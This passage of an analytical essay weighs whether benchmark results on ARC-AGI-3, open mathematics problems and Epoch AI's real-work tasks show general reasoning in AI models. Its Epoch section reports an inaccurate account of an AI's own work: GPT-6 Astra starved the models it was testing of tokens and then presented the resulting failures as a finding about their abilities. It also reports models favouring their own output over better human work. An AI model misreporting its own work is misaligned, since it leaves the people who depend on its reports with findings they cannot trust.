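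The example is weaker than that. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness helped greatly with at least one game outside that set. Bp35 was also harder for people: one in seven of those who tried it finished, compared with half for tr87. The contrast shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send moves correctly, so the input format does not explain its 0 per cent on tr87 without the harness.

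Other purpose-built harnesses have raised scores further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 per cent on the public games with this harness. The 99 per cent came from two Claude models. When one scored below 80 on a game, the other played it too, and the researchers kept the higher score. The 99 per cent is therefore not a test of a single model playing a game for the first time, though combining models is a legitimate way to build a good player.

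According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet decided to accept general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test, but to reject harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Most of the evidence supports this distinction. Chollet acknowledged that different companies' settings might make comparisons uneven, and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs. The foundation now publishes scores with both harnesses.

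The scores with retained reasoning are better evidence about general reasoning than the standard scores, because deleting a model's thoughts adds an auxiliary demand that the human players did not face. The standard scores measure a narrower ability, how well a model can manage with only its own notes. The March scores of below 1 per cent are therefore weaker evidence against general reasoning than they first appeared, since nobody knows how much of the failure came from the harness.

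### Solvers that do nothing else

Several small programs built only for grid puzzles do surprisingly well, which makes a high score weaker evidence of a general ability. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper awards to several of them, including the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, and CompressARC, which has no training before it is given a puzzle. Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Case and Danger searched for short programs that reproduce the examples, without using a neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

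| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | about 45% | about 8% |
| CompressARC | 20–34% | about 4% |
| Vakde's model | 44% | 7% |
| Case and Danger's program | – | 13% |
| A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | – | 36% |

Faisal reports that the last of these scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for the 2026 competition. The winning score in 2025 was 24 per cent. The model is thousands of times smaller than the leading language models and was not built on one. The table is only a rough comparison because some of its scores come from public puzzles and others from private ones.

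According to Vakde, so little training is enough for ARC-AGI-1 partly because the training puzzles contain every concept that the evaluation puzzles need, so a solver only has to recombine familiar concepts. The small solvers' fall from about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 to 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that they had learned enough to handle short combinations of those concepts but not longer ones.

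These systems also show a problem with Chollet's definition. They start with very little knowledge and learn from very little data, so on grid puzzles alone the formula could rate them above a large language model that scores twice as high. The large model would rate higher only if the scope included other work, such as programming or answering questions. An efficiency score is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning unless it covers a broad range of tasks.

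People have built specialised solvers for the games too. The winner of a 2025 trial competition was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games, mostly by searching widely until something worked. Frontier models scored below 1 per cent the following March, though on different games.

### Practice aimed at the format

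Even when the test puzzles are private, a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful attempts. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this happened with both earlier versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". The winning team of 2025 openly used many artificial puzzles.

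The evidence about the commercial models is indirect. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does, so its training data clearly included something about the format. But ARC's colour code has been public since 2019 and appears in many web pages and computer programs, so the model's use of it does not show that Google trained the model on puzzles in bulk, or how much such training would have helped.

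The foundation responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This protects against a developer who trains a model on the 25 public games, but less well against one who generates thousands of varied games with a 64-by-64 grid, no instructions and levels that get harder. Companies had more than five months to do this between the launch and Astra's result, and the foundation cannot inspect how they train their models. As with GSM1k, testing commercial models also carries a small risk of leaking the private games.

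The published results contain no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on such games. If it did, Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience, and Astra's efficiency would be much lower. The official score would stay the same because it counts only the moves a model makes within the game. A score of 99.9 per cent could therefore reflect very fast learning with little prior experience, or fast learning of one type of game after enormous practice at it.

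Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the format while keeping the reasoning demands the same, as Chase and Ericsson did when they gave Steve Faloon letters instead of digits. They might describe a game's events in sentences instead of showing a grid, or make some of its rules work only most of the time. They would need to test people on the same changed games, since some changes would make the games harder for anyone.

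### Right answers from unintended rules

In the invented puzzle above, the larger shape is on the left in both examples and in the test. A solver who thinks the rule is "turn the left-hand shape red" will give the correct answer without noticing size. The mistake would show only on a grid with the larger shape on the right.

Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such cases in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles grouped by the idea they test, such as "inside and outside", and asked models and people to state the rule as well as give the answer. When the models received the grids as text, the best models' answers were about as accurate as people's. But the models' rules relied on superficial features of the examples more often than people's rules did, and captured the intended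 idea less often. When the models received the grids as pictures, their answers were much less accurate, although the models often stated the right rule and failed to apply it.

Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas in one format and underestimated it in the other. However, models, like people, may state a different rule from the one they used. An unintended rule is not always worse than the intended one, since two examples are seldom enough to determine a single rule. An unintended rule counts against a solver mainly when it fails on further cases that the intended rule would get right.

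It is harder to keep relying on a wrong rule in the games. If a player misunderstands the guards in tu93, the next few moves will usually reveal the mistake, and later levels combine everything from the earlier ones. The designers still expected a system to find an occasional exploit, such as a way to finish a 20-move level in two moves, so they limited the credit for beating the human baseline.

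Astra's notes and programs give some direct evidence that it had grasped the rules. In its notes, it recorded positions, the state of each mechanism and the order of planned changes in a compact notation of its own. In separate runs with a code-execution tool, it wrote a program to navigate tu93's maze, then others for combat and the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. A system that was only repeating successful sequences of moves would not have needed these programs.

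### Why a fourth version

A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar grid game in fewer moves than most people who finish it. The score could not have come from stored solutions or from a collection of skills that each fit only one game, because the games were private and differed from one another. It also counts against the idea that models need instructions or worked examples for each new task.

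But a single skill at small grid games would produce the same score. All 135 games use the same screen and controls, each has a series of levels, and none involves chance. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the form and purpose stay the same from one game to the next, and only the content changes. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but not proof of artificial general intelligence, and points out that the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games.

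The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new version will test whether a system can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Critics could fairly complain that the standard for general reasoning rises whenever a system meets it. The foundation answers that each version measures only the remaining gap between AI systems and people, so it needs a new test when systems close the gap on the old one. That is a reasonable way to run a series of benchmarks, but it means that failure on a new version would not invalidate what a system had shown on the previous one.

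A new version is also most informative at launch, before developers can train on anything like it. The launch scores for ARC-AGI-3 had that advantage, but the harness deleted the models' reasoning. If the foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-4 at launch with their reasoning intact, and tests people under the same conditions, it will avoid both problems for the first time in the series.

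## Proofs of open mathematical problems

If nobody has solved a problem, no model can have memorised the answer. A model may have memorised answers to ordinary benchmarks, and the best models now get nearly full marks on even the hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers.

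In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems. In November alone, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026). The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Scott Aaronson discussed these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Two earlier OpenAI releases provide more evidence about reasoning, because more is known about the attempts behind them.

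### Infinite speed in a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In words, for a fluid of constant density,

outside force = acceleration + momentum carried by the flow + pressure gradient − effect of viscosity.

Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out its motion. For about 90 years mathematicians could not tell whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Only one of the seven had been solved before September 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

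OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up as it shrinks. The terms on one side of the Navier–Stokes equation grow without limit, but they cancel so exactly that the force on the other side stays smooth. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones.

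An unreleased model produced the proof by running as many agents, copies that each work through long tasks on their own. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, out of 300 billion for all the problems tried. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which would put the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. OpenAI executives told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

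OpenAI's staff steered the agents at several points. They chose the problems, and asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that smooth flows can break down. They also set the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

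Giving the agents the Euler solution resembles the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, in which most students could use the fortress story only after someone told them it was relevant. The agents had found the Euler solution themselves, and any specialist would see the connection. But the staff decided that it mattered and chose to focus the effort there, so the result is better evidence that the system can develop an idea into a very hard proof than that it can choose the idea unaided.

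### Where the method came from

The solution to an open problem may still rely on a remembered method, as the answers to simple mathematics questions did in Ruis and colleagues' study. For Navier–Stokes, the origin of the method was publicly disputed.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on these equations with Alpöge. Scientific American reports that about a year earlier, Buckmaster had taken up an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who saw a possible way to make the equations break down using a part of them that others often overlooked. Buckmaster and Alpöge explored this approach with Anthropic's models. They made slow progress until 15 August, when they used the approach to prove that the Euler equations can break down.

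OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI started using the method after hearing of this unpublished work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. For example, Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result involved an outside force, while OpenAI's did not. OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely.

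Who deserves credit depends on what OpenAI knew and when. The result's strength as evidence about reasoning depends more on how much of the method already existed where the system could have learned it or looked it up. The agents could read stored web pages, so they may have had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach even if nothing leaked from Buckmaster. The rumour may also have helped by leading OpenAI's staff to think such problems were now within reach.

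The proof could use a borrowed method and still be more than imitation. Buckmaster and Alpöge also started from other people's approach, and needed about a year and a language model to get a result from it. Mathematicians usually work this way, so it would be unfair to require an AI system to invent everything it uses. But skill at adapting one field's known methods is compatible with both accounts of the system's success. If all the tools came from the study of fluids, the transfer was fairly near by Barnett and Ceci's measure, however hard the problem was.

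### 372 problems out of about 4,000

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, a total needed to interpret these results.

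The success rate was therefore 372 out of 4,000, or about 9 per cent, and the rate for complete solutions was lower, because the 372 include partial progress. Someone who knew only about the successes might expect the model to solve most open problems, rather than to fail on about ten of every eleven like these.

A 9 per cent success rate does not show that the model reasons badly, since all 4,000 problems were previously unsolved. There is also no human score to compare it with, because no mathematician has tried 4,000 open problems in a row. Experts may have tried and failed for decades to solve some of the problems, while others may have been open only because nobody had spent a week on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of open problems, also notes that, for earlier AI solutions, it is often unclear how significant the problem was or how hard people had tried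 to solve it.

The average also doesn't show how the model's chance of success varied between problems. It might have had a 9 per cent chance on every problem, or it might have been almost certain to solve 372 that suited its methods and had no chance on the rest. The many-narrow-skills account predicts something like the second pattern, with successes concentrated on problems where nobody had yet tried a standard technique. If the model reasons in a general way, its success should depend more on a problem's difficulty than on its branch of mathematics. Researchers could check this by asking mathematicians who don't know which problems the model solved to rate all 4,000 for difficulty and closeness to known methods.

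Other releases omit the number of problems attempted. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens at public prices. That is cheap, but it excludes the cost of any failed attempts on other problems. The September effort included all six Millennium problems then open and solved one. OpenAI moved the agents off the other five early, so those are not clear failures.

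### What a proof checker adds

Many attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the successful one. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof. Lean can identify that proof however many wrong ones there are. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent, but the principle is similar.

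Suppose one of 10,000 proposals is good and the only judge is a person or a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. The judge will probably approve the good proposal but also about 500 bad ones, so an approved proposal has only about one chance in 500 of being the good one. A system that produces brilliant work once in 10,000 attempts could therefore look brilliant in mathematics and useless in a field without a reliable check, even if it reasoned equally well in both.

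Checking also matters in reinforcement learning, because a program can check millions of proofs and pieces of code. To judge research plans or graphic designs, developers have to rely on people, who are slow, or on other models, which may make the same mistakes as the model being trained.

Lean confirms that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that anyone can follow the argument. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz says Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the October manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, so mathematicians had to read the arguments in the rest.

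### Work that people have to judge

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

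*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting an average of 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did better at well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

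Newer models did not change the overall verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, though they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in a field where the model would have to check its own work.

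*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), isolates judgment by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two scored close to chance and the third scored below it.

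With 92 pairs, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. The best August score is therefore about two standard errors above guessing, and the decline by November may be noise. The gap of around 27 points between the newer models and people is too large to dismiss as noise. But the labels are experts' opinions about proposals, not results of the research. People disagreed with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, and a model could sometimes be right when the experts were wrong.

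Results on freelance work are also low but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, although an improved harness contributed to the rise.

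### Missing context or missing checks

The models may reason in a general way but lack context, which would reconcile these results with the proofs. A mathematics problem states everything the solver needs to know, whereas an employee's task depends on what colleagues care about, what has already failed and what the last customer complained about. The models may instead be extremely skilled where a program can check the answer, because developers can train them heavily on such work and select the best of many attempts.

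Both interpretations predict that an AI system will write strong proofs but perform poorly at unfamiliar jobs. Their predictions differ when the amount of context and the ease of checking vary separately, as in these examples.

| Task | If the problem is missing context | If the problem is missing checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Good | Good |
| Judge which open problems in mathematics will prove fruitful | Good, since the relevant literature is public | Poor |
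| Plan a company's research with little background | Poor | Poor |
| Plan the same research with full background | Good | Still poor |

If the first reading is right, models should approach expert standards in subjects without automatic checking once they have the documents and experience that experts have. If the second is right, they should lag in those subjects until developers find another reliable way to grade the work.

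Some of Epoch's examples are evidence against the explanation that models fail because they lack context. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although it had designed the experiment and had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. TASTE is further evidence against this explanation if the proposals gave models most of the information the experts used, though experts also draw on years of seeing projects succeed and fail.

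Such mistakes do not prove that a system lacks general reasoning, because people make them too. Apple's researchers made a very similar mistake when they marked models wrong on river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

Automatic checking is not a complete explanation either. A computer can easily tell whether a run of the card game Slay the Spire was won, yet the best model that Mantell and Stewart mention wins 20 per cent of runs at the hardest setting, while top players win an estimated 85 per cent. Programs can check both mathematics and software, but GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 on Epoch's mathematics index and trails it on software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The developer's choice of what to train on probably matters too. Models also already do some open-ended work well. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, asked Fable 5.2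 for the most impressive thing it could make and thought the resulting video was at the level of a human expert. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" AGI, with gaps that no longer come from simple errors.

The results fit the missing-checks explanation somewhat better than the missing-context one, but the comparison is unequal. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the model had thousands of agents, several days and staff to redirect them. Epoch gave weaker, public models one attempt each. Some of the apparent difference between mathematics and office work may therefore come from differences in models and effort. Epoch could find out how much by giving its tasks to the same internal system with similar resources, and by having its staff grade a single final answer chosen by the system.
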